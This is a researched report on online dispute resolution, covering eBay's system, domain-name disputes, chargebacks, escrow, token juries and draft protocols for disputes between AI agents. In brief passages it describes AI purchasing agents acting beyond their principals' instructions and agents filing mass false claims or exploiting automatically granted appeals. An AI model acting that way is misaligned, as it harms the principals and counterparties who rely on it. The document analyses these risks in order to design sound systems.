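Most of this history comes from *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017), by Colin Rule, who ran the system from 2003 to 2011. In 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor who ran an online ombudsman's office at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, started a pilot project with eBay. Users could send him their problems through a link on an obscure help page, and he quickly received many cases.

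The pilot grew into an independent company, SquareTrade. Over the next eight years its mediators resolved several million disputes about feedback, the public ratings that eBay's buyers and sellers give each other. Rule explains that SquareTrade could not deal with many other disputes because it was outside eBay's network. It could persuade two users to withdraw their ratings, but it couldn't refund a payment. In 2003 eBay brought the work in-house and hired Rule as its first full-time employee for disputes.

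Rule expected eBay to act as a mediator, but he estimated that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up with the cases. Mediation would also have left the hardest cases open, because a seller who already has the money can stall. His team therefore wrote software that took every case to an outcome and brought in people only in exceptional cases.

The team also changed the vocabulary. Until then, a buyer whose parcel had not arrived could only file a "fraud alert", and a buyer who did not pay was officially called a "non-paying bidder" ("deadbeat" in the forums). The new names, "Item Not Received" and "Unpaid Item", describe a problem without blaming anyone.

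### What happened to a claim

The process had three steps, and either side could move the case to the next one without the other's consent. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, give the deadlines that applied that year. Suppose a buyer receives a used camera with a broken shutter:

1. She opens a case within 30 days of delivery and picks from a form what is wrong and what she wants. The software turns away claims that eBay does not cover, such as a change of mind.
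2. The software writes a first message from her answers, and the seller can reply in his own words. They have three business days to agree.
3. If they don't agree, she can ask eBay to decide. Within 48 hours, eBay tells her whether she will get back the price and the original shipping cost.

Buyers could not write the first message because eBay's data showed that an angry opening usually spoiled the conversation. Sellers cared more about their ratings and were more likely to start politely.

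A winning buyer could never get more than the price and shipping. If a faulty phone battery set fire to the buyer's house, eBay would refund the phone, but the buyer would have to go to court to recover the damage to the house. This cap reduced most decisions to whether to give a refund. Vehicles and business equipment had separate schemes with higher limits and long lists of covered defects. A buyer of a used machine, for example, could claim for hidden damage only if it stopped the machine working and cost more than $1,500 to repair.

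eBay prevented some disputes altogether. If a buyer started to worry after four days, the software could tell her that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average. Another common argument was over who paid to send an item back. eBay added fields for return terms to the form that sellers fill in to list an item, and showed the answers to buyers more prominently. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter, according to Rule.

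### Unpaid items and the automatic first appeal

Sellers complained mostly about buyers who won an auction and never paid. The seller still had the item, so the loss was usually just eBay's fee of 1% to 2% of the price. Software handled these cases from start to finish. The seller reported the unpaid item, and the buyer had seven days to pay, show that he had already paid, or refuse. The seller could then end the discussion and give the buyer a "strike", or the two could cancel the sale and eBay would refund the fee.

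At first, eBay expelled any buyer with three strikes. Professional buyers objected that they would eventually collect three because they made so many purchases, so eBay changed the rule to expel only buyers who got too many strikes in too short a time.

Buyers could appeal against a strike by filling in a form to explain why it was a mistake. They did not know that the software granted every first appeal, whatever they wrote. People reviewed only second and later appeals, which made up 2% of the total. Rule says a few thousand appeals a year needed a person, while Del Duca and colleagues write of tens of thousands of human interventions. Both figures are tiny compared with the tens of millions of unpaid-item cases.

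The automatic appeal worked without determining who was right because a wrong decision did almost no harm. A dishonest buyer escaped one strike, but the next one still counted.

### How good are the figures?

The usual figures for eBay's system come from its own staff, chiefly Rule, who later co-founded a company that sells such systems.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 1% of purchases led to a problem | Rule's 2017 article |
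| More than 60 million disputes a year | Rule's slides from November 2010, and later articles |
| $100 at stake on average | Internal data from March 2010 |
| 90% of disputes resolved entirely by software | Rule's slides from November 2010 |

These figures are old, and they don't fit together well. If 60 million disputes were 1% of purchases, eBay's users would have made 6 billion purchases a year. But the slides, *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), give only "more than 1 billion" items listed a year. One listing can sell many copies, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Either the rate was well above 1%, or the 60 million included disputes over PayPal payments made outside eBay. The 2017 article still gives 60 million, although eBay's sales had been growing by about 13% a year, so the later articles probably just repeat the older figure.

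The 90% figure needs even more care because it seems to include the unpaid-item cases. If those made up 40 million of the 60 million disputes, software closed 14 million of the other 20 million, or 70%. In many of those 14 million, the buyer and seller will have reached their own agreement through the messaging system. The 90% figure is impressive as a measure of cost, but it doesn't mean that a program judged 90% of the disputes.

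Rule also tried to show that the system paid for itself. Rule, in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, analysed hundreds of thousands of buyers' accounts and calculated for each one

activity ratio = spending in the three months after ÷ spending in the three months before.

The ratio was about 108% for buyers who had not filed a dispute in the month between, 114% for those who had, and 117% for those who had reached an agreement with the seller, the highest of any group. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than those who had not filed one. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks spent less afterwards.

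Rule concludes that people trust a marketplace more after seeing it deal with a problem. That is plausible, but the disputes weren't randomly assigned. People who have just started to shop heavily on eBay are more likely both to run into a problem and to keep spending more. The result for slow cases is easier to believe, and suggests that a quick answer matters more than a perfect one for small claims.

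In a rare independent check, Edwards and Theunissen (2007, *Creating Trust and Satisfaction Online*) surveyed about 400 British and Irish eBay users between October 2005 and January 2006. Two-thirds had had a problem with a transaction. Of the users who rated eBay's handling of disputes, 48% were satisfied and 27% were dissatisfied. About a third of both buyers and sellers who had been through a dispute reported no satisfactory outcome. Yet 93% were satisfied with most of their eBay transactions, and 98% with most of their online shopping in general, so Edwards and Theunissen doubted that dispute resolution explained why people trusted eBay.

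Many of the survey's respondents came from eBay's chat rooms, where people with complaints tend to gather. The survey also covered an earlier system, which was weaker for buyers who had not paid through PayPal. If the seller ignored such a buyer for ten days, eBay closed the case and left the buyer to try SquareTrade, the police or a consumer body. This may partly explain why a third of respondents were unhappy.

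### What sellers objected to

*Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, from the online sellers' trade website ChannelX, quotes eBay confirming that algorithms decided some cases by the same process as its staff. Readers' comments were scathing. One wrote that eBay found for a buyer within minutes even though the buyer refused to return goods he called faulty. These anonymous stories come from people who lost, so they show that sellers distrusted the system but don't show that it was biased.

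eBay does have a conflict of interest, because it sets the fees, ranks the listings, suspends the accounts and also decides the disputes. Rule concedes that users rarely see it as impartial. He defends the system by arguing that sellers are repeat players with more resources, so a fair system has to compensate for their advantage. That argument fits a professional shop facing a one-time buyer better than it fits someone selling an old phone. None of the figures above shows how often eBay decided correctly.

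eBay did accept outside review in one area. Some car buyers were threatening sellers with a bad rating unless they got something extra, and one bad rating could cost a car dealer more than $1,000 in lost sales. In 2005 eBay's car division asked for a solution, and eBay began sending complaints about such ratings to three outside organisations in rotation. The complainant paid $130, which covered the whole cost of the scheme and discouraged dealers from challenging every bad rating.

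It makes no sense to spend $130 reviewing a $100 refund. It would be much cheaper for an outside auditor to check a random sample of decisions each year and publish separate error rates for buyers and sellers. Any private system that decides agents' disputes should have these audits from the start.

### Which of eBay's advantages mattered most?

eBay had several advantages at once. The same few types of dispute kept recurring, it had full data on each sale, it could move money and suspend accounts, and it paid for the system out of its revenue. Its own record can't show which of these mattered most, but two other systems had only some of them.

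| | eBay | Domain-name policy | EU platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes covered | A few common types | One type | Almost any online consumer purchase |
| Can the other side refuse to take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Who carries out the decision? | eBay or PayPal | The company that registered the name | Nobody |
| Who pays? | eBay | Normally the complainant | The European Commission, for the website |

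The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) deals with people who register web addresses that exploit someone else's trademark. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, adopted it in 1999. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts the policy in the contract with the registrar, the company that sells the address. A trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

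The only remedies are to cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), a consultation draft that keeps these rules, requires the registrar to wait ten business days after a decision and then carry it out, unless the holder shows that it has gone to court. The holder can't sell the name to someone else while the case is pending. A French company can therefore recover a name from a holder in Vietnam without asking a court in either country.

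The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, is the busiest of the five bodies that hear these domain name cases. It handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, after 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO says it has handled more than 80,000 cases over 25 years. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that the other four bodies made about 44% of the decisions published in 2025.

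Complainants in domain name disputes nearly always win. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) shows that 94.2% of outcomes in the second quarter of 2025 were transfers and about 5% were denials. Many of the transfers were probably blatant cases that the domain holder did not bother to defend. But the complainant also chooses which body hears the case, and a body that often ruled for holders would lose business. eBay rotated its three outside reviewers to avoid this problem.

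The UDRP shows that a private decision can take effect worldwide without a common marketplace, as long as someone bound by the same rules controls the thing in dispute. But it has always been too expensive for small claims. WIPO has long charged $1,500 for a simple case because a human expert decides it.

The European Union's platform had the opposite problem. It was free to use and covered nearly every online purchase by a consumer, and sellers had to link to it from their websites. But it could only pass on the consumer's request that the seller agree to use an outside dispute body, which the seller could ignore or refuse.

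The European Union's online dispute resolution platform had between two and three million visitors a year, according to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished it. Sellers responded positively to only 2% of complaints, so about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body. These figures imply roughly 10,000 complaints a year and at least 10,000 visitors for every case that went forward. Some sellers may have settled privately after receiving a complaint, and the 200 would not include those cases. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

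It had no way to make a seller respond, though it had enough visitors that publicity clearly wasn't the problem. Of eBay's advantages, control over the money or the account therefore seems essential to a dispute system, while the platform's willingness to pay determines how small a claim can be.

### Why the UN could not agree on global rules

In 2010 UNCITRAL set up a working group to write rules for small cross-border disputes over online sales. The plan had three stages: the parties would negotiate, then a neutral person would help them settle, and finally an arbitrator would decide. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* reports that countries agreed on the first two stages but not on the third.

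They disagreed about whether a consumer could accept binding arbitration at the time of purchase, which American law generally allows and EU law restricts. Legal scholar Riikka Koulu's *One Click Too Much?* describes this as a choice between one click, which both buys the goods and accepts arbitration, and two, where the second click accepts arbitration after a dispute has arisen. A shopper who doesn't make the second click gets only a recommendation.

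Supporters of one click argued that it gave consumers an enforceable decision on claims they would never take to court. According to Koulu, opponents replied that arbitration can be expensive, keeps consumers out of court and may favour companies that use it often.

In 2012 the group tried having a separate set of rules for each approach. But someone would have had to keep a list of which countries followed which rules, and it was unclear which rules would apply to a shopper who bought something while abroad. The group had earlier rejected a simpler idea, making decisions bind the seller but not the consumer. That idea looks like the best compromise available, since the seller writes the terms and can allow for the risk in its prices.

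In 2015 UNCITRAL gave up trying to write rules and asked instead for a description of online dispute resolution that did not specify the final stage. It adopted the resulting Technical Notes in 2016. The UN General Assembly's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016) recommends them to all states but describes them as non-binding.

Neither version of the draft rules would have helped the retired machinist in Stuttgart much, because neither gave anyone the power to transfer the money. Several delegations pointed out that enforcing an award abroad costs too much for a small claim, so a binding award for his $40 would have been worth little more than a recommendation.

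Businesses went without binding rules for a different reason. The split was about consumers, and the 2012 plan had put disputes between businesses under the binding rules. UNCITRAL could perhaps have finished just those rules, although some delegations also feared that simplified arbitration would weaken ordinary arbitration. Instead, UNCITRAL now monitors what platforms do. UNCITRAL (2026) describes a classification in which complaint systems built into a marketplace, such as eBay's, are a separate type.

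### What two agents can copy without a marketplace

What eBay did before the sale is the easiest part to copy because it needs only a shared format. If the format for agents' order proposals had required a refund field, the Singapore supplier's agent would have had to state its no-refund term in the offer, and a simple check in the German agent's software could have rejected the offer.

The two sides can also put deadlines and a refund cap into their terms. A cap suits the German manufacturer, which wants its money back rather than damages for a delayed project. eBay's polite, prewritten opening messages matter less when neither side can get angry.

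Returns are a bigger difficulty. If the camera buyer has to send the camera back to get her refund, she gains little by lying about the shutter. But the manufacturer could get a refund and keep a copy of every photograph. eBay's basic scheme excluded services, and Del Duca and colleagues explain that disputes over services are much harder because there is nothing to return and quality is often a matter of opinion. Downloaded data can't be meaningfully returned either, and the quality of the labels may also be a matter of opinion. Software could settle the dispute over the record, but a person, or perhaps an AI decision-maker, would still have to look at the gear teeth.

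eBay also saw both sides of every sale. Matching logs from two agents are almost as good for a single deal, but nobody sees the whole market. If one selling agent sent the same bad photographs to 300 buyers, eBay would soon have noticed the pattern, while 300 separate buyers would each think they had been unlucky.

eBay's control over accounts is the hardest thing to replace. The UDRP offers a possible model, because competing registrars all have to use the same dispute policy. Large agent providers or payment companies could require their customers to accept one policy, and stop serving any customer that ignored a decision. A supplier with regular customers would pay $300 to avoid losing service, but a seller that consists of only an agent and a cryptocurrency wallet would open another wallet.

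No organization has ICANN's position in trade between AI agents, either. Registrars must accept ICANN's dispute policy to sell .com addresses, but a seller who dislikes an agent provider's policy can use a different payment protocol. The other option is for someone to hold or reverse the payment, as escrow schemes and card networks do.

eBay rejected filing fees for ordinary disputes because hardly anyone will pay $30 to argue over $50. It could instead spread the cost of handling disputes over all its sales, and it benefited if buyers came back. If 1% of purchases lead to a dispute and each dispute costs $5 to handle, the cost is five cents per purchase. That is trivial for the $900 set of photographs but more than half the value of most agent payments, which are for less than ten cents. For payments that small, the sensible policy is to have no dispute process and to stop buying from sellers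 that disappoint.

### When filing a claim costs nothing

eBay's users tried to exploit every new process as soon as it appeared, Rule recalls. Some sellers completed a sale and then reported it as cancelled to get their fee back, until eBay began asking the buyer to confirm. That fix depends on the buyer being a different person. An operator who runs both the buying agent and the selling agent can have each confirm whatever the other one reports.

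The effort of filing a dispute gave people some reason not to make false claims. If a false claim for $40 takes half an hour of an employee's time, at a cost of $20, it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 50%. If an agent can file the same claim for one cent, the chance only has to be above one in 4,000. A dishonest company could therefore dispute every purchase, and so could an honest company that had told its agent to save money wherever possible.

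A deposit that the winner gets back would discourage this without putting off honest buyers. If A is the refund, p is the chance that a false claim succeeds and f is the deposit, a false claim gains A with probability p and loses f with probability 1 − p. Ignoring the cost of filing, it stops being profitable when

f ≥ pA ÷ (1 − p).

| Chance that a false claim succeeds | Deposit for a $40 claim | Deposit for a $900 claim |
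|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.11 | $47.37 |
| 20% | $10 | $225 |
| 50% | $40 | $900 |

An honest buyer with a 90% chance of winning would lose only $22.50 on average from a $225 deposit and could recover $900. Sellers who contest a claim should also have to put down a deposit, because an agent can reject every complaint as easily as another agent can file one. The table also shows that a less accurate process needs a larger deposit. If false claims succeed half the time, the deposit must be as large as the refund, an amount many honest buyers would not risk.

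Domain-name cases offer weak evidence that fees deter mass filing. Between 2023 and 2025, chatbots made complaints much easier to draft, but WIPO's caseload grew by less than 2%. Parties did submit AI-written documents, and WIPO reports that the panel in one 2025 case warned that AI-generated responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has checked them. Another possible explanation for the slow growth is that trademark owners had few extra cases to bring.

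Agents would also learn rules that eBay could keep quiet. Automatically granting first appeals worked because an ordinary buyer appealed at most once and never found out that approval was automatic. An agent provider with 100,000 customers would see the pattern within days. Rule has also published it, so a language model may have been trained on it. If a platform granted first refunds as freely, an operator with 10,000 wallets could claim 10,000 refunds, or $400,000 at $40 each.

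A system for agents therefore has to work even when everyone knows its rules, as the UDRP does with its published decisions. Open rules also help because two honest agents that can both predict the result have no reason to file. The system can still be lenient towards first offenders if it identifies them by verified company instead of by wallet.

A three-strike limit would expel a busy purchasing agent in an afternoon, so penalties should depend on the share of an agent's deals that go wrong. But an agent could keep that share low by making thousands of one-cent purchases, much as some eBay users built up good ratings with many tiny sales. Weighting each deal by its value would make this trick far less useful.

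## Can payment systems and escrow enforce a decision without a court?

Whoever controls the money can carry out a decision by moving it. A card network can take a payment back from a supplier in Singapore without asking a court there or in Germany, and an escrow holder can keep the money until the dispute is over. The loser can still go to court to recover the money, but hardly anyone would pay for a foreign lawsuit over $300, so the first decision usually stands.

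### How a chargeback moves the money

Suppose the German manufacturer paid for the $900 set with a company card. Two banks then stand between the companies. The issuer gave the manufacturer its card, and the acquirer handles card payments for the supplier. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer complains to its issuer, since only an issuer can start a chargeback. The issuer gives one of the permitted reasons, here that the goods were not as described.
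2. Mastercard automatically credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, before anyone has ruled on the labels.
3. The acquirer either accepts the loss or rejects the chargeback with evidence, such as the agents' messages. If it rejects the chargeback, the money automatically moves back.
4. The issuer can give up or press on. In some cases it must first make a "pre-arbitration" filing, and an acquirer that ignores this for 30 days has to pay.
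5. The issuer can then ask Mastercard to rule. The acquirer has 10 days to respond, but if it stays silent at this stage, Mastercard still decides the case.
6. The bank that loses has 45 days to ask Mastercard to reconsider.

Mastercard considers the merits of the filing and whether each bank followed the rules at every stage. The manufacturer and the supplier are not parties to this process, so it is not arbitration in the New York Convention's sense. The ruling settles which bank bears the loss, but the supplier could still sue the manufacturer in Germany for the price.

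Visa's deadlines are similar. Cardholders usually have up to 120 days to complain, and merchants have 30 days to respond in each phase, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. When Visa (2016) presented its current process to merchants, a dispute over goods had three stages of up to 30 days each and a fourth stage of 10 days. A buyer who complains on the last day could therefore still be waiting for a ruling seven months after the purchase.

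The process works across borders because every bank accepted the network's rules when it joined. It also partly limits the effect of the no-refund term, since the networks generally treat a complaint about misdescribed goods as separate from the seller's refund policy.

Seeking a ruling makes little sense for small sums. Visa has charged $600 for one since April 2025, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software. If the loser pays that fee, a bank should ask for a ruling only if its chance of winning is at least C ÷ (A + C), the formula used earlier for arbitration. That minimum is 94% for a $40 dispute, 67% for $300 and 40% for $900. Most small disputes will end sooner, when one of the banks gives up.

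### When the agent went past its limits

The manufacturer can dispute wrong labels under an existing chargeback reason, but a complaint that its own agent should never have bought the photographs is much harder to fit into one. Payment law mostly concerns whether the customer authorised a payment, and an agent that misreads its instructions has permission to pay but not to make this purchase.

American law has three versions of the test, which Goodwin compares.

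| Payment | Rule | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | The payment probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access |
| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can still dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
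| Wire transfer or a company's payment order | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who lends her card to a relative or co-worker is liable for everything the borrower spends, even beyond an agreed limit, until she tells the bank to stop the spending. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that nobody has settled whether an AI agent counts as such a borrower, and found no guidance from the American consumer finance regulator by November. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, which on the current reading is a purchase the customer authorised.

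Regulation Z gives customers more room to dispute a charge, and some will abuse it. A shopper who dislikes what her agent chose can claim that she did not accept the goods or that they were not delivered as agreed. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear that loss in practice, and a merchant with too many chargebacks can lose its ability to take cards.

Reshmi Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, makes the same distinction between fraud and misunderstanding in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. Suresh considers fraud reasonably well covered. If the agent authenticated properly, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk, as with other authenticated payments. There is no settled answer when a cardholder claims that the agent misunderstood, and without a signed mandate issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

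The card networks' technical categories don't fit agent payments either. FBT Gibbons explains that a card payment is initiated either by a cardholder who is present or by a merchant the cardholder approved earlier. If an agent finds a new seller two weeks after receiving its instructions, its payment fits neither category. The usual online identity check, 3-D Secure, also checks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm. If it detects a data centre instead, it may text a passcode to a phone the agent does not have.

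### What the card networks have written for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's summary, section 4.1.23 of the 24 October edition of Visa's rules sets out the duties of agent platforms. A platform must verify the cardholder's identity and get their consent before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder set. The platform must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a platform.

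Section 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action the agent platform takes, so she bears the loss from an unexpected purchase, as a principal usually does under contract law. A platform that ignores her criteria breaks Visa's rules, but those rules give her no new way to recover the money from it. Goodwin notes that following the rules probably protects a platform from network fines but not from its customers' contract claims.

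Visa did not add a dispute procedure for agents, so the ordinary chargeback reasons still apply. The 120-day retention requirement may also be too short, because a buyer who complains on day 119 could reach the later stages of a dispute after the platform has deleted the confirmation.

Mastercard has handled agent payments mainly through Agent Pay, which lets registered agents pay with a substitute card number. FBT Gibbons found in spring 2026 that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. In September the company added a "trust framework" and began testing a score for how likely it is that an agent started a payment. According to Chargeflow, the announcement did not cover disputes.

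American Express went further for its own cardholders. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported, it announced cover for mistaken purchases by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe a future benefit with several conditions:

- The card must be an American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions.
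- The purchase must deviate from those instructions.
- The cardholder must first try to return the item, where that is possible.

American Express would then cover the whole price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. It may refuse claims based on instructions nobody can verify, such as a request for the "best" or something "really nice". The employee in Anthropic's experiment whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned might get nothing, because the agent did not depart from any instruction. The German manufacturer would get nothing either, because its card isn't American and the seller, not its agent, caused the problem with the photographs. Suresh adds that the promise protects the cardholder but does not specify what the merchant loses.

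Asking a person to approve each payment avoids most of these problems. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November with all three card companies, requires the user to confirm every payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Chargeflow reports that pre-approved purchases are planned, and these will probably lead to the harder disputes.

### Rules on the way in Britain and the EU

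British and EU law treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the form it agreed with its bank. If that form is a digital key, and the German agent used the key, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

Article 76 of the EU's current Payment Services Directive, from 2015, is more promising. It lets a payer ask for a refund of a payment made through the seller if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A $225,000 card payment for the $900 set seems to qualify if a court treats the manufacturer's general mandate as the authorisation. The bank would reply that the agent approved an exact amount when it paid. Banks can also exclude the article in their contracts with businesses, so it is more useful to a consumer such as the retired machinist in Stuttgart.

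A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of that directive. The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but the regulation is unlikely to apply before late 2027 because of its transition period.

Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent must get their confirmation for every contract, only some, or none. If a seller pays the agent's provider to recommend it, the provider would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Chargeflow notes that the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, after which companies would have 12 months to prepare.

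The British Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, asks how the standards for consent and authentication, and the liability for unauthorised payments, need to change for agents, according to Linklaters. Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026) gives the deadline for replies as 6 October, and Chargeflow found no government response by 16 November. New rules on payments that the customer authorised but the agent got wrong would help more than new rules on unauthorised payments.

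### Escrow when a payment can't be reversed

None of this applies if the German agent pays in USDC through x402. FBT Gibbons points out that the protocol gives no one a right to reverse a payment. A refund is a new payment that the supplier must choose to make. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze tokens, but normally does so only for a court or a government agency.

The parties therefore have to arrange protection before they pay. With escrow, the German agent sends the money to a third party or a program instead of to the supplier. The supplier sees that the money is there and delivers the files. If the manufacturer does not object within, say, 14 days, the supplier gets paid. If it does object, the money stays in escrow until both sides agree or someone decides the dispute.

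A program can hold the money and count the days, but a person may still have to judge the labels. One common arrangement uses three digital keys, any two of which can release the money. The manufacturer and the supplier each hold one, and a neutral person holds the third and uses it only if they disagree. She can't steal the money alone, and neither company can block a payment that she and the other company support.

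Escrow has a price even when nothing goes wrong. If the supplier borrows at 8% a year, waiting 21 days for $90,000 costs it

90,000 × 0.08 × 21 ÷ 365 ≈ $414.

Escrow protects the buyer at little cost, but the supplier will want a higher price in return. It also shifts the ability to stall to the buyer, who can keep the delivered files and object to everything in the hope of a discount. A deadline for objections and a deposit from the objector would discourage this.

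For the $90,000 collection, an ordinary licensed escrow company seems better than a program. The company has an address, so a court can order it to hold the money or correct a mistake. It probably costs too much for a $40 transaction.

### Juries of token holders

Kleros, which has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, offers a cheaper neutral decision-maker. Anyone can become a juror by buying its token, PNK, and locking some up in a "court" for one kind of dispute. For each case, a program draws jurors at random, often three, and each person's chance of selection is proportional to the tokens they have locked up. The jurors read the evidence online and vote, and a program can then release the escrow to the winner.

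In Kleros, jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and the deposits that the minority loses. This rule draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever answer seems most obvious, and it relies on that answer being the truth. A party can pay to appeal to a larger jury, of seven and then fifteen, and the last result determines which jurors lose tokens.

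For a specialist question it may not be. Suppose a juror earns a fee of $10 if she votes with the majority and loses a deposit of $20 if she doesn't. She used to inspect gears and is sure that a mark is a crack, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the others will see it. Ignoring her share of other jurors' deposits, an honest vote is worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −$11

on average, while voting for "scratch" is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1. The reward pays her to predict the other jurors instead of using what she knows. Separate courts for people with a relevant skill make this less of a problem, but nobody checks most jurors' qualifications.

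By the mid-2020s Kleros had decided well over a thousand cases, many of them about whether an entry belonged on an online list. According to Colin Rule's figures, eBay's dispute system handled more than that every hour. Kleros has shown that its jury system can work, but not that it can handle large numbers of disputes between agents.

A court has enforced an award based on a Kleros ruling at least once. Maxime Chevalier described the case on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog in 2022. A landlord and a tenant in Mexico had agreed that an arbitrator would settle any dispute over their lease, and that he would put the question to a Kleros jury and base his award on its ruling. The landlord claimed unpaid rent, the jury sided with him, and the arbitrator wrote the ruling into an ordinary award. A court in the state of Jalisco enforced it in 2021.

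The human arbitrator was important because the court had a familiar document from a named person to enforce. The German manufacturer could use the same structure to bring a jury's ruling under the New York Convention. But the Mexican award was domestic, and a foreign court might be less comfortable with an arbitrator who adopts the decision of anonymous jurors. Nobody can check the jurors for conflicts of interest, and one could work for the supplier.

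Votes weighted by wealth are also open to capture. The betting site Polymarket sends disputed results to holders of another token, UMA, who can also lose tokens for voting with the minority. In March 2025 they had to settle a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. They decided that Ukraine had agreed, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. News reports traced about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, to one holder using three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its own guidance but refused to refund anyone.

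Someone who holds a quarter of the votes lacks a majority but can change what the other voters expect, and the gear inspector's calculation shows why they may then follow. No one would pay for that many votes to win a dispute over a $900 set of photographs. The danger would grow if one jury decided thousands of similar disputes, because an attacker who swayed the first decision could profit from all of them.

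### Two draft protocols for agents' disputes

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) is the most detailed plan for combining escrow with a panel. Stone (2026) published the current draft in September through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company that would choose the pool of arbitrators. The acknowledgements credit much of the design to a brainstorming session among nine agents.

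Under the draft, an agent can flag a problem, but only a principal or its authorised delegate can file a dispute. Code settles disputes over the record, such as a broken hash or a purchase outside the mandate. A panel handles disputes over performance, and the money stays in escrow until the case ends.

| | Deals up to $1,000 | Larger deals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Who decides | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
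| Target for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Escrow period | 7 days | 21 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |

The fee would be $4 for the trial batch, $90 for the modest set and $1,000 for the full collection, reduced from $9,000 by the cap. The winner gets the fee back. The loser also pays the arbitrators 2% of the price ($0.80, $18 or $1,800) "from the losing party's escrow". That works if the buyer loses, but it is less clear how a losing seller would pay, because the draft does not require sellers to deposit anything.

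These prices are far below those of arbitration. A buyer who wants back the full $900 risks $108, so filing is worthwhile with at least an 11% chance of winning, compared with 77% at the ICDR. But the fee depends on the price of the whole purchase, so if the manufacturer wants only $300 for the bad labels, it still risks $108 and needs at least a 26% chance.

The details suit the German purchase less well. The engineer opened the files some days after they arrived, which might be too late to dispute the two smaller deals, since the money is released if no one objects. Each side can submit at most 20 files and 10 megabytes of evidence, and a sample of 30 sharp photographs could exceed both limits. To prevent harassment, the draft also suggests limiting a principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days. Read literally, this limit would prevent a company with fewer than 200 transactions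 in that period from filing any disputes.

In a more worrying example from the draft, an agent told to book a hotel in "Portland" reserves a $250 room in Maine when its principal meant Oregon. The panel gives the buyer $175 back and leaves the hotel side $75, although the hotel provided the room the agent booked. Contract law would normally hold the buyer to that booking. The buyer also loses half its $25 filing fee because it did not win completely. A manufacturer that recovered a third of its money might face the same deduction.

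The draft also contradicts itself about what happens if a panel misses its deadline. Its table of settings gives the buyer a refund, but its text says that a missed deadline must not decide the case and recommends keeping the money in escrow while a new panel takes over. In the April version, both called for a refund, so Stone seems to have revised the text and forgotten the table. The new rule is better because a guaranteed refund would reward a buyer for flooding the panel with cases until it ran late.

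The German manufacturer could not use the protocol yet because the first version covers only deals between businesses in the United States. It leaves consumer and cross-border disputes for later. Stone also lists open questions for a 90-day trial, including whether principals will write acceptance criteria that software can check. He says about 40% of Kleros's cases depended on unclear specifications, but gives no data to support the figure.

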